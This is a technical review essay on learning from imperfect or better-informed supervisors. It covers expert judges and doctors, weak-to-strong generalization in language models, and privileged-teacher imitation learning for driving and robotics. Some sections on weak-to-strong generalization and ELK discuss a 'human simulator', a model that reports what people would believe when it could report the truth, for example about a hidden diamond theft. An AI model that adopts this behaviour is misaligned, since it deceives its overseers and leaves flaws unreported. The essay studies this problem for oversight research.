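Most judges in this analysis worked from written profiles, which limits what we can learn from it about extra evidence. It mainly tests whether a model can remove inconsistency, and removing inconsistency alone seems to bring little improvement for experienced doctors and business people.

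A recent experiment found larger gains among non-experts on unfamiliar problems. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate average monthly high temperatures in cities around the world, without telling them whether they were right. Models fitted to the estimates were more accurate than the estimates themselves, and the gains were largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere. Some participants may not have realized that the seasons there are reversed. A model would have learned that mistake if everyone had made it, so the gain suggests that many errors differed from person to person or from city to city.

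### Testing what the expert adds

A more direct test looks only at cases with identical inputs X, which the algorithm cannot tell apart. If an expert's decisions still predict the outcomes among them, the expert must be using something outside X. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors, who could also examine the patients, decided whom to admit to hospital.

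Exact matching left too few patients to compare, because the 2,893 patients had 669 different combinations of the nine facts, most shared by only a handful of people. The team therefore formed seven larger groups that simple decision trees, with at most three questions in a row, could not usefully divide any further. Among the remaining 724 patients, the doctors' decisions still predicted who within each group would need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital. The decisions therefore reflected something that the simple trees did not capture, though some of it could have been a more complex reading of the same nine facts.

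But adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which is within the margin of error. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had one of the bad outcomes. They had good reason to be cautious, because missing a serious bleed is worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. But as training labels, "admit" decisions are a poor guide to which admitted patients are in danger. Extra evidence can therefore make labels more informative without making them accurate enough for a student to benefit from copying them in full.

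If some true outcomes are known, a system can use the expert only where the expert helps. Alur and colleagues considered a policy that leaves one of the seven groups to the doctors and makes the same decision for everyone within each of the other six. It would have decided 86% of cases automatically and admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. It would also have caught 97.4% of the patients with bad outcomes, short of the 99% that medical guidelines expect. A student trained only on the doctors' decisions couldn't find such a policy, because those decisions don't show in which group the doctors' judgment helps most.

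Experts also differ in how well they use extra evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. The researchers collected extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant had an out-of-state address. These details helped a model predict the decisions of the more accurate judges, who were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances. The less accurate judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misconduct. A student that had to learn without these details would lose useful information behind the more accurate judges' decisions, but it would also avoid some of the less accurate judges' errors.

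### Decisive facts and simple rules

A model can have a lower error rate than the judge it imitates and still do worse in the rare cases where the judge knows a decisive fact that isn't in the records. Suppose the judge makes 50 careless errors in 1,000 cases. The model avoids them all, but it gets 20 other cases wrong because it lacks facts that the judge used to decide them correctly. The model still makes 30 fewer errors overall.

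*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of facts that came up in bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, but were not in the data. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Another had a case pending in a different county. Two defendants faced the same charge of family assault, but the magistrate treated them differently because one attack was much more serious.

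The researchers fitted simple decision trees to the decisions of 21 magistrates in 22,361 cases. In about 18% of the cases, none of the good trees for that magistrate could predict the decision. The researchers read the records of 100 such cases, and all involved either a mistake on the form or information missing from the data. After they removed every unpredictable case, small trees matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Removing the cases that the trees got wrong necessarily raises this figure, but the result still suggests that much of what a magistrate decides follows from a few recorded facts. The most widely used were the defendant's age, the number of earlier warrants and flags for certain kinds of offence.

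A student can learn any mistake in a rule of this kind, so even one that never sees the courtroom would probably repeat many of the judges' errors, including giving too much weight to the current charge. But the study didn't examine what released defendants went on to do, so it can't show which rules were mistaken.

The magistrates' rules also differed from one another. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed on them only about 55% of the time. A student trained on the decisions of all 21 magistrates, without knowing who decided each case, would average out some of these differences. For example, if some magistrates are too harsh on young defendants and others too lenient, their errors partly cancel out, even though each magistrate's errors are predictable from the data once we know who decided the case.

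## Weak supervisors whose errors a strong student can or cannot predict

Bail judges sometimes err because of evidence that a model of their decisions never receives. But a supervisor can also have the same evidence as the student and be worse at the task. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI created this situation with language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, to study what will happen when people train AI systems whose work is too complicated for them to check. Small models stood in for the people and large models for the future systems.

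### How far the student gets past its supervisor

The method has three steps. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. A large model trains on those weak labels. Finally, a fresh copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which shows what it can do with a perfect supervisor. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

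If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were closer in size. For reward models, which predict which chatbot answer people will prefer, it was only about 0.1. EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

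These gains are surprising because both models read the same text. The supervisor's label depends only on the student's input, so a student that learned to predict the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake. The real students did better because they didn't fully learn to imitate the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents the task well after pretraining, so the weak labels mainly have to indicate which task to perform.

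A student more capable than its supervisors may also learn their mistakes. Suppose people label computer code as safe or unsafe, and overlook a certain kind of flaw. A model could fit their labels by judging whether the code is safe, or by predicting what the people will say about it. The two strategies give the same answers except where the people are wrong, and there the training rewards predicting their mistake. Theorists call a model that follows the second strategy a human simulator. Its labels would be no more accurate than those of the people who trained it, even if it could recognize the flaw.

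The OpenAI students showed some of this behaviour. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, though identifying that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but this result may not carry over to human supervisors. No one had pretrained these models to predict the outputs of small language models, whereas future systems will probably learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may make human errors much easier for them to predict.

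### Errors at the same rate, with different results

To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues replaced the natural errors with artificial ones. They began with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a larger model's fixed internal features, and used science questions from the SciQ dataset. Each supervisor used only the first k features, while the student used all of them, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly by ignoring the other features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

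The students were hardly more accurate than these supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The agreement wasn't complete, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a light penalty on large weights.

The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with the correct ones and flipped some of these at random until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels had been. Students trained on the new labels were much more accurate than the labels. Nothing in a question could help a student predict whether its label was flipped, so the errors averaged out.

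A third test combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. For example, if a supervisor is right 75% of the time, randomly flipping 20% of its labels lowers their accuracy to 65%. The student can get back to about 75%, but it keeps the supervisor's own mistakes.

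Deliberately adding noise to weak labels is a poor defence against errors the student can predict. When Burns and colleagues tried it in their main experiments, students copied the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate. If a supervisor always gives the wrong answer to some question, flipping 20% of its labels still leaves 80% of the labels for that question wrong.

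The next experiment fine-tuned whole models on six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak model. In the others, the team flipped correct labels:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- where that model was most confident and right

The PGR varied widely between the sets. Students trained on the weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. When the flipped labels were on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster, since length is easy to detect. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. The supervisor's accuracy alone was therefore a poor predictor of how good the student would be.

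The last experiment made copying the supervisor trivial. Burns and colleagues ended every prompt by stating the weak model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asking what the student thought. They tested ordinary training and the confidence loss, a method that had worked well on the original tasks. The confidence loss blends the supervisor's label with the student's current best guess, which allows a confident student to overrule its supervisor. For example, if the supervisor gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct and the student leans towards "incorrect", an equal blend sets the target probability of "correct" at 30%.

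| PGR | Original prompts | Prompts containing the weak label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit was no longer clearly above zero. A plausible reason is that a student that quickly learns to read the verdict from the prompt will adopt it as its own best guess, so blending that guess into the training target corrects nothing.

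Even a student that copies errors may have learned something useful. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy with the original strong model's features. After the strong model was trained on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on weak labels had improved the features, much as TRAM can learn a useful feature extractor from wrong labels, and correct labels were then needed only to train the probe.

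### When copying one mistake means making others

A strong student can fail to copy a weak supervisor's mistake even when the input fully determines that mistake. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain why in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If a mislabeled example closely resembles many correctly labeled ones, a student that treats similar examples alike can't copy the mistake without getting some of the others wrong.

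Their test case is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that uses a numerical summary of each review's meaning has more difficulty copying it. If a glowing review mentions a "horrible" villain but never uses "incredible", the rule labels it negative, but the student tends to label it like other glowing reviews.

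The theory considers examples that share the same true class, of which the supervisor mislabels a fraction α. Each example has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Let U be any large enough group of correctly labeled examples that the student could get right along with their neighbours, and let N(U) be all the neighbours of that group. The data satisfy the expansion condition with constant c if

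P(N(U) | mislabeled) > c · P(U | correctly labeled).

This means that any large group of correctly labeled examples must have neighbours among a large share of the mislabeled ones. If c is 0.9 and U contains 80% of the correctly labeled examples, then more than 72% of the mislabeled examples have a neighbour in U.

With two classes and a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the bound takes only a few steps. Suppose the student is right on a fraction g of the correctly labeled examples and a fraction h of the mislabeled ones. Its true error is (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − h). Its disagreement with the labels, D, is (1 − α)(1 − g) + αh, because it contradicts the label whenever it gets a mislabeled example right. Subtracting one from the other gives

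student's error = D + α(1 − 2h).

Expansion ensures that h is at least cg. The theorem also requires the student to fit the labels fairly well, with D no greater than (1 − α + 3cα)/4, which forces g to be at least ¾. Therefore

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2).

If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, c is 0.9 and the student disagrees with 20% of the supervisor's labels, the student's error is at most 13%. If the student sometimes gives neighbouring examples different labels, the full theorem adds a term to this bound that grows with the share of examples where this happens.

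Lang and colleagues estimated c for the film reviews by generating paraphrases with language models. The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the theorem, and the student's errors are the highest across five training runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Estimated c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

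The theory correctly distinguished the class where the student improved on the rule from the class where it didn't. However, the test covered only one task, and the search for the group with the worst expansion was approximate, so the real values of c could be lower.

The theorem assumes that the supervisor always gives the same input the same label, which is not true of a supervisor with extra evidence. But the theorem allows any definition of a neighbour, so we can extend it by treating each example as a pair of student input and extra evidence, and calling two examples neighbours if they have the same student input. A student without the evidence must treat neighbours alike. If the evidence causes the supervisor to err equally often on every input in a class, c can be almost 1. If the errors are concentrated on certain inputs, c falls. In the earlier example with 250 long inputs, all the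 wrong labels were on long inputs and 94% of the correct ones were on other inputs. Most correct labels therefore had no mislabeled neighbours, so c was 0 and the bound did not guarantee any correction.

### Which errors the student keeps

Theorists have since studied which errors pass from supervisor to student. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the supervisor fits random noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct some of the resulting error. The student can't improve on the supervisor this way if the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, because the supervisor's weights are already small enough, or too small, and the student's penalty only shrinks them further.

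In this model, the best penalty equals the noise variance times the ratio of features to labeled examples. With a noise variance of 1, 100 features and 200 labels, it is 0.5. A student can improve on a supervisor whose penalty is 0.1, under the right conditions, but not on one whose penalty is 1. A student with a penalty better suited to the task, such as one that shrinks unimportant features more than important ones, can outperform even a supervisor with the best ordinary penalty.

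More weak labels don't always help either. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave the supervisor and student the same linear model, with no penalty on either. The student still did better when the number of weak labels fell within a certain range. With too few labels, it learned too little about the task, and with too many, it could reconstruct the supervisor's weights, including their errors. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues observed a similar pattern in 2025 when distilling language models, where adding supervisor-labeled examples beyond some point reduced the student's advantage towards zero.

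In the reversed setting, more labels also help average out unlearnable errors. A real supervisor probably makes learnable errors too, so with a larger training set the student can avoid the unlearnable errors while learning to repeat the learnable ones.

The student's gain over its supervisor also depends on the mix of examples in their training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors misled by irrelevant features that often accompany the right answer. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a weak supervisor may partly judge the animal by the background. The student sees the background too, so it can learn the resulting mistakes. In their linear model, the student always outperforms such a supervisor, given enough weak labels, if unusual backgrounds are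 equally common in both sets of training data. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the difference and can vanish even with unlimited labels.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the student a second time on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. This consistently improved results on image benchmarks across ten pairs of models. EleutherAI also tried filtering, removing the 10% of examples whose weak labels differed most from a simple probe's predictions, but its students generally did worse than with ordinary training.

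If students inherit only some of their supervisors' errors, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. Li and Cai analyse the choice among several supervisors for a student that keeps only the errors it can represent. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent, and supervisor B has a squared error of 9, of which the student can represent only 1. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated and that the student can represent the truth.

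| Labels used for training | Error of the labels | Error of the student |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 4 |
| B alone | 9 | 1 |
| Most accurate mixture (69% A, 31% B) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Best mixture for the student (20% A, 80% B) | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Choosing by accuracy would mean picking A over B, or the first mixture over the second, and getting a worse student both times. Li and Cai prove that this kind of mistake can make the student's loss arbitrarily large relative to the best choice, and that a modest number of correct labels can prevent it. The expected loss from using n correct labels to choose the mixture is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, where m is the number of supervisors. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has.

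These results cover linear students trained with squared loss, and all the experiments used synthetic data. In one constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had a strong pattern and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. In related work on language models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that students benefit from supervisors with complementary knowledge, and that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

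### Would hiding the supervisor's evidence help?

These findings support part of the case for hiding evidence from the student. Students copied their supervisors almost perfectly when the prompt revealed the supervisor's verdict, and extra evidence can have a similar effect if it lets the student work out that verdict. A student that doesn't see the evidence can't tell when it misled the supervisor, and may learn the right answer from the other labels.

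But none of the supervisors in these experiments had extra evidence, and random flips are an idealized substitute for the errors that evidence causes. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise is very different from the human errors they care about. Real evidence may mislead a supervisor more often on some topics than on others, or always in the same direction.

For example, suppose a supervisor checks answers to science questions with the help of a written explanation. It always accepts right answers, but persuasive explanations also lead it to accept 30% of wrong ones. The student sees only the question and the answer. Of the answers the student can recognize as wrong, 70% are labeled "incorrect", so it learns to reject them. Of the answers it can't judge, half of which are right, 65% are labeled "correct", so it learns to accept them too readily. With random flips at the same overall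 error rate of 15%, only 50% of the answers it can't judge would be labeled "correct".

Hiding evidence from the student also removes whatever that evidence reveals about the truth. Randomly flipping labels doesn't test the effect of this loss, because a student loses nothing useful by not knowing which labels were flipped. By contrast, a student that can't read a good explanation may be unable to answer a difficult question without it.

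The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a similar idea from an earlier competition on getting AI models to report what they know. In the example, a model answers questions about a diamond guarded by a camera. A thief can put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera so that a person watching believes the diamond is still there. The model might know about the theft but learn to answer as the person would. Some entrants proposed randomly hiding parts of the input so that the model couldn't tell which clues the person had seen.

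The Alignment Research Center objected that the model could still make its best guess at the person's answer despite its uncertainty about the clues. Likewise, a student without its supervisor's evidence can still pick up any learnable error. Other entrants proposed compressing the model's information so that it could answer questions but not determine what a person would believe. The organizers awarded this idea a prize because they thought it would make simulating a person harder, but they could still imagine ways for it to fail.

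No one appears to have published an experiment that deliberately withholds an error-prone supervisor's evidence from a stronger student. The closest tests train language models on a teacher's word-by-word predictions for text the student has written. *DOPD* (2026) compared giving hints to the teacher only, the student only, or both. When only one received hints, the student improved slightly more than usual at the very start but later got worse and produced less varied output. Giving hints to both avoided this decline, but the final improvement was smaller than with no hints.

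*DAPD* (2026) similarly found that giving the teacher and student the same information preserved performance. It attributes the loss under unequal information to teacher predictions that depend on a reference solution and that the student cannot reproduce. These results show that withholding evidence from the student can do harm, but the evidence was meant to guide the teacher towards good answers, so they don't show what happens when the evidence causes the teacher to make mistakes.

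SciQ would suit a direct test because its questions come with supporting passages. EleutherAI trained models on versions with and without the passages, but gave the supervisor and student the same version. Researchers could instead give the supervisor passages, some of them misleading, and train two students on its labels, the first with the passages and the second without. Comparing the students would show whether hiding the passages helped. A third student, also without passages, could train on correct labels randomly flipped at the supervisor's error rate. If it did much better than the second student, the errors caused by the passages must have been partly predictable from the questions alone.

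## Robots and driving agents taught by a teacher that sees the full scene

In the cases so far, the student gives one answer per example, and it can usually learn the average of the teacher's labels without trouble. A robot or a driving program makes a long series of decisions, and the average of several correct actions can be wrong. Suppose a teacher can see past a parked truck, and steers left around it when the left side is clear and right when the right side is clear. A student that can't see past the truck learns the average steering angle and drives straight into the truck.

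The danger depends on how much of the teacher's evidence the student can infer from its own input. In the best-known success, the student could infer nearly all of that evidence.

### Learning by Cheating

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a student program to drive through simulated towns with a single forward-facing camera. The student receives the camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The teacher receives an exact map of the surroundings instead of the image, with lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians marked.

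In the first of two training stages, the teacher learns to drive by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The teacher takes the map as input and predicts the points the car should pass through next, which a simple controller converts into steering, throttle and braking.

In the second stage, the student learns to predict the teacher's points from the camera image. It trains first on the recorded trips, then drives by itself while the teacher supplies the right points for every situation the student gets into. This last step uses a method called DAgger to teach the student how to recover after drifting off course, which a student that imitates only a good driver's trips never learns.

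In a new town and new weather, the student completed every route in the original benchmark for CARLA, the simulator. On NoCrash, a harder benchmark that counts serious collisions as failures, it completed 85% of the routes in dense traffic under the same conditions, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered:

| How the student learned | Routes completed |
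|---|---|
| From the autopilot's recorded trips | 20% |
| From the teacher, on the recorded trips | 16% |
| From the teacher, with the student driving | 64% |
| From the teacher, on the recorded trips, with answers for every command | 96% |
| From the teacher, with the student driving and answers for every command | 100% |

The teacher helped because it could produce an action in any situation and for any command. From one image of a junction, the student could learn what to do if told to go left, right or straight on. Replacing the autopilot with the teacher brought no improvement by itself.

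The images also seem to have contained most of the information the teacher had. Chen and colleagues tested both the teacher and the student on NoCrash, using a later version of the simulator. In a new town but familiar weather, the student completed 100%, 94% and 51% of the routes in empty, regular and dense traffic, while the teacher completed 100%, 95% and 46%. In unfamiliar weather, the student's scores fell to 70%, 62% and 39%, while the teacher's barely changed. Weather alters the image but not the map the teacher uses, so the student probably did worse because it had trouble reading the image.

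Researchers have since applied the same approach to other machines. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) lists recent examples, including humanoid robots and robot arms that retrieve objects.

### The lighthouse

Imitating the teacher can fail completely when the student can't recover the teacher's evidence. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call this mismatch between teacher and student the imitation gap in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, and one of their examples is a one-dimensional lighthouse task.

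An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor. The goal is at one end, −N or N, with equal probability. The teacher sees which end has the goal and walks straight to it. The student remembers where it has been but sees only i steps in each direction.

A sensible student picks a direction and walks until the end comes into view, which takes N − i steps. Half the time the goal is at that end, i steps away. Otherwise the student turns around and walks 2N − i steps to the other end. The remaining distance therefore averages N steps, and the total averages 2N − i.

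A student that imitates the teacher behaves very differently. At the start, its input is the same in every episode, but the teacher goes left in half of them and right in the other half. The student therefore learns to go left with a probability of 50%. The next position is just as ambiguous, so it flips another coin there. It wanders at random until it is within i steps of an end, which takes (N − i)² steps on average, and only then heads for the goal. For a student that sees one step in each direction, the average journeys are:

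| | N = 4 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4 steps | 20 steps |
| Best possible student | 7 steps | 39 steps |
| Student that imitates the teacher | 13 steps | 381 steps |

More training data can't fix this, because choosing between the two actions with equal probability minimizes the imitation loss. Always taking the more probable action doesn't reliably fix it either. The two actions are tied, so small random differences in training decide which one the student takes at each position, and it could step left at one position and right at the next forever.

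Weihs and colleagues prove that the averaging result for labels also holds for actions. A perfect imitator learns the teacher's action probabilities, averaged over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. The consequences are worse for actions than for labels, because the average of correct actions may not be a good action. In the corridor, an agent without the goal's location would do best to search for it. The teacher never demonstrates this search because it already has the location.

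The teacher's actions in this example are all correct, but a student without the teacher's evidence has no grounds for choosing them. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images, when the teacher receives a close-up of the relevant part of the image.

Sometimes the right action for the student is one the teacher never takes. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent must choose one of four doors. The first always gives 1 point but needs a ten-digit code, which never changes. Of the other three, one chosen at random each time gives 2 points, and the other two each lose the agent 2 points. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. The imitating student doesn't know, so it opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it should open the first door.

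### Switching between imitation and reward

One remedy is to let the student learn from reward where imitation can't work. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The agent can learn that looking increases its reward, but this is slow. In the four-door task, each digit of the code is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 59,049 possible codes, and an agent that tries actions at random will almost never open the first door.

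Many researchers therefore train the student by imitation first and by reward later. Here that makes matters worse, because the student begins the reward stage with a habit of opening the wrong doors and still has to find the code by luck.

Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, chooses between imitation and reward separately for each situation. It adds a second output to the student's network and trains this output only to imitate the teacher. Where the second output can't predict the teacher's action, the teacher is probably using evidence the student lacks. The student's main output minimizes

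w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reward loss), with w = e^(−αd).

Here d is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the second output's, and α sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls as d grows. In the corridor, d is about 0.69 until the student sees an end, so if α is 4, the weight on imitation is only 6%. After that, the student can predict where the teacher will go, so d drops to nearly 0 and the weight rises to nearly 100%.

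In the four-door task, the student can learn which door to choose from reward and copy the code from the teacher. ADVISOR, which combines imitation and reward, earned the full 1 point. Training with reward alone earned 0, imitation alone earned −0.59, and other combinations of the two earned −0.17.

The results were more mixed in realistic simulated homes. ADVISOR reached a given position 88% of the time, compared with 79% for training on reward alone and 77% for imitation alone. It found a given type of object 30% of the time, compared with 32% for reward alone, although it had learned much faster early on.

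ADVISOR can also protect the student from some wrong teachers. In a grid with deadly lava, Weihs and colleagues had the teacher give random instructions whenever the student came close to the goal. The score from imitation fell from 0.88 to 0.02, while ADVISOR's fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. The second output can't predict random instructions, so the weight on imitation falls and the student learns mainly from reward. ADVISOR probably wouldn't protect the student from a consistent mistake, because the second output would learn to predict it, keeping the weight on imitation high, and the student would copy it.

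### Inferring hidden conditions from experience

Another remedy gives the student a memory, in the hope that it can infer what the teacher knew from its own experience. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) to teach a four-legged robot to walk without a camera.

In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 numbers describing hidden conditions, such as ground friction, load weight and the strength of each motor, into 8 numbers that the robot's controller receives. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the controller together.

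A real robot can't measure these conditions directly, so a second network learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. This is possible because a leg that slips or carries a heavy load doesn't move as commanded. Kumar and colleagues collected this network's training data while the simulated robot walked using estimated conditions, so the data included the stumbles that bad estimates cause.

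| Controller | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| With the true hidden conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA, which estimates the 8-number summary | 73.5% |
| Trained without information about the conditions | 62.4% |
| With estimates of the original conditions | 56.5% |
| RMA's controller without the estimates | 52.1% |

RMA closed 80% of the gap between a controller trained without the hidden conditions and one that has them while running. Estimating the original conditions worked much worse. Kumar and colleagues note that different conditions can affect the robot's movements in the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart, and that the estimate only has to lead to the right action. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of trials and got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70%, though the simulation had contained no stairs.

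RMA resembles Vapnik and Izmailov's knowledge transfer, and it works because the robot collects evidence about the hidden conditions just by walking. In the lighthouse corridor, by contrast, the student's history contains no information about the goal until an end comes into view, and a network that estimates the goal from that history gives the student no incentive to go to an end and look.

How much a student can infer from its history also depends on how predictable the world is. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure the doubt at each step as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, given everything the student has seen and done. Their student draws a state at random according to the probabilities of all the possible states, then acts as the teacher would in that state. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the student's reward falls short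 of the teacher's by at most twice the sum of the doubts over all steps. For example, a doubt of 0.1% at each of 100 steps lowers the reward by at most 0.2 compared with the teacher's. In the corridor, the doubt is 50% at every step until an end comes into view, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Song and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots that had to act from camera images. Imitating a teacher that knew the exact state became less competitive with plain reinforcement learning as the researchers added random noise to the motors. A teacher trained with extra motor noise sometimes produced a better student than the teacher best suited to the actual conditions. One likely reason is that the noise-trained teacher's actions vary less between similar states, so it matters less if the student mistakes one state for another.

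### Changing what the teacher does

If a teacher relies on things the student can't see, researchers can change the teacher, most simply by hiding those things from it. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this in *LEAD* for a standard rule-based teacher in CARLA. The original teacher brakes for people and vehicles the student's camera can't see. It also drives with thin safety margins because it knows exactly how fast every other car is moving.

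The new teacher ignores anything outside the camera's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and allows more room for oncoming traffic when it turns at a junction. The researchers trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each teacher. With the new teacher, the student's driving score, which combines progress and safety on a scale up to 100, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 m.

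The teacher scored 73 on the long routes both before and after the changes, so what it gave up had greatly hurt the student without improving the teacher's score. But the new teacher is more cautious as well as less informed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. With more data, more sensors and clearer route directions, the student eventually reached 62. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to small errors that build up when a student learns only from recorded trips.

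Rewriting a teacher by hand requires knowing which of its habits cause trouble. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, automated this by training the teacher and student together. At each step, the teacher's reward is

task reward − D(teacher, student),

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. The teacher therefore learns to stay out of situations in which the student can't copy it. A second term adjusts the teacher's network directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. Producing a camera image for every step of the simulation would be slow, so a third network learns to predict the student's action from the teacher's input.

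The first test of the method was a maze where the teacher can tell the safe path from lava and the student can't. A teacher trained without the penalty took the path through the maze, and its student failed to follow. A teacher trained with the penalty walked around the maze instead, and its student reached the goal in every test.

They then tested it on a simulated drone that has to avoid pillars and on a robot arm that has to open a drawer. The teachers receive the positions of the pillars or the drawer handle, while the students have to infer them from camera images.

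| Student's training | Drone | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded runs | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best of three other methods | 35% | 63% |
| New method without changes to the teacher | 38% | 61% |
| Full new method | 46% | 88% |

The version in the fourth row keeps one feature of the new method, a final layer shared by teacher and student that converts their internal features into actions. For the drone, this version achieved most of the improvement over DAgger without any change to the teacher. The further rise from 38% to 46% is uncertain because it comes from three training runs with widely varying results. Changing the teacher clearly mattered more for the robot arm. Even the drone's best students succeeded less than half the time, while all the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time.

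The most interesting result is how the teachers' behavior changed. The drone turned its camera towards where it was flying, and the arm approached the drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle. Neither teacher needed the camera, but both now showed their students how to keep the useful parts of the scene in view.

### Training the teacher on what both can see

A penalty creates a trade-off between the teacher's own success and the student's ability to follow it. *RAIL* (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning; Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) avoids this trade-off by removing the private evidence from the teacher's internal representation.

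Two encoders convert the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers, called codes. For each batch of moments, training adjusts the encoders so that the teacher's code for a moment is more similar to the student's code for that moment than to the student's codes for other moments. Details that only the teacher sees don't help with this matching, so they tend to drop out. Another loss term pulls matching codes as close together as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains a controller on the teacher's codes, and after training the same controller runs on the student's codes.

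The method also has to stop the controller from influencing the encoders. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would put the private evidence back into the teacher's code, because using that evidence increases the reward.

Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL on tasks that require the student to search. In Corners, the goal is in one corner of a grid, and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the student has to cross a field of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring square, but the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see more. In CollectHealth, the student gathers five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, but the student has to find them with a camera.

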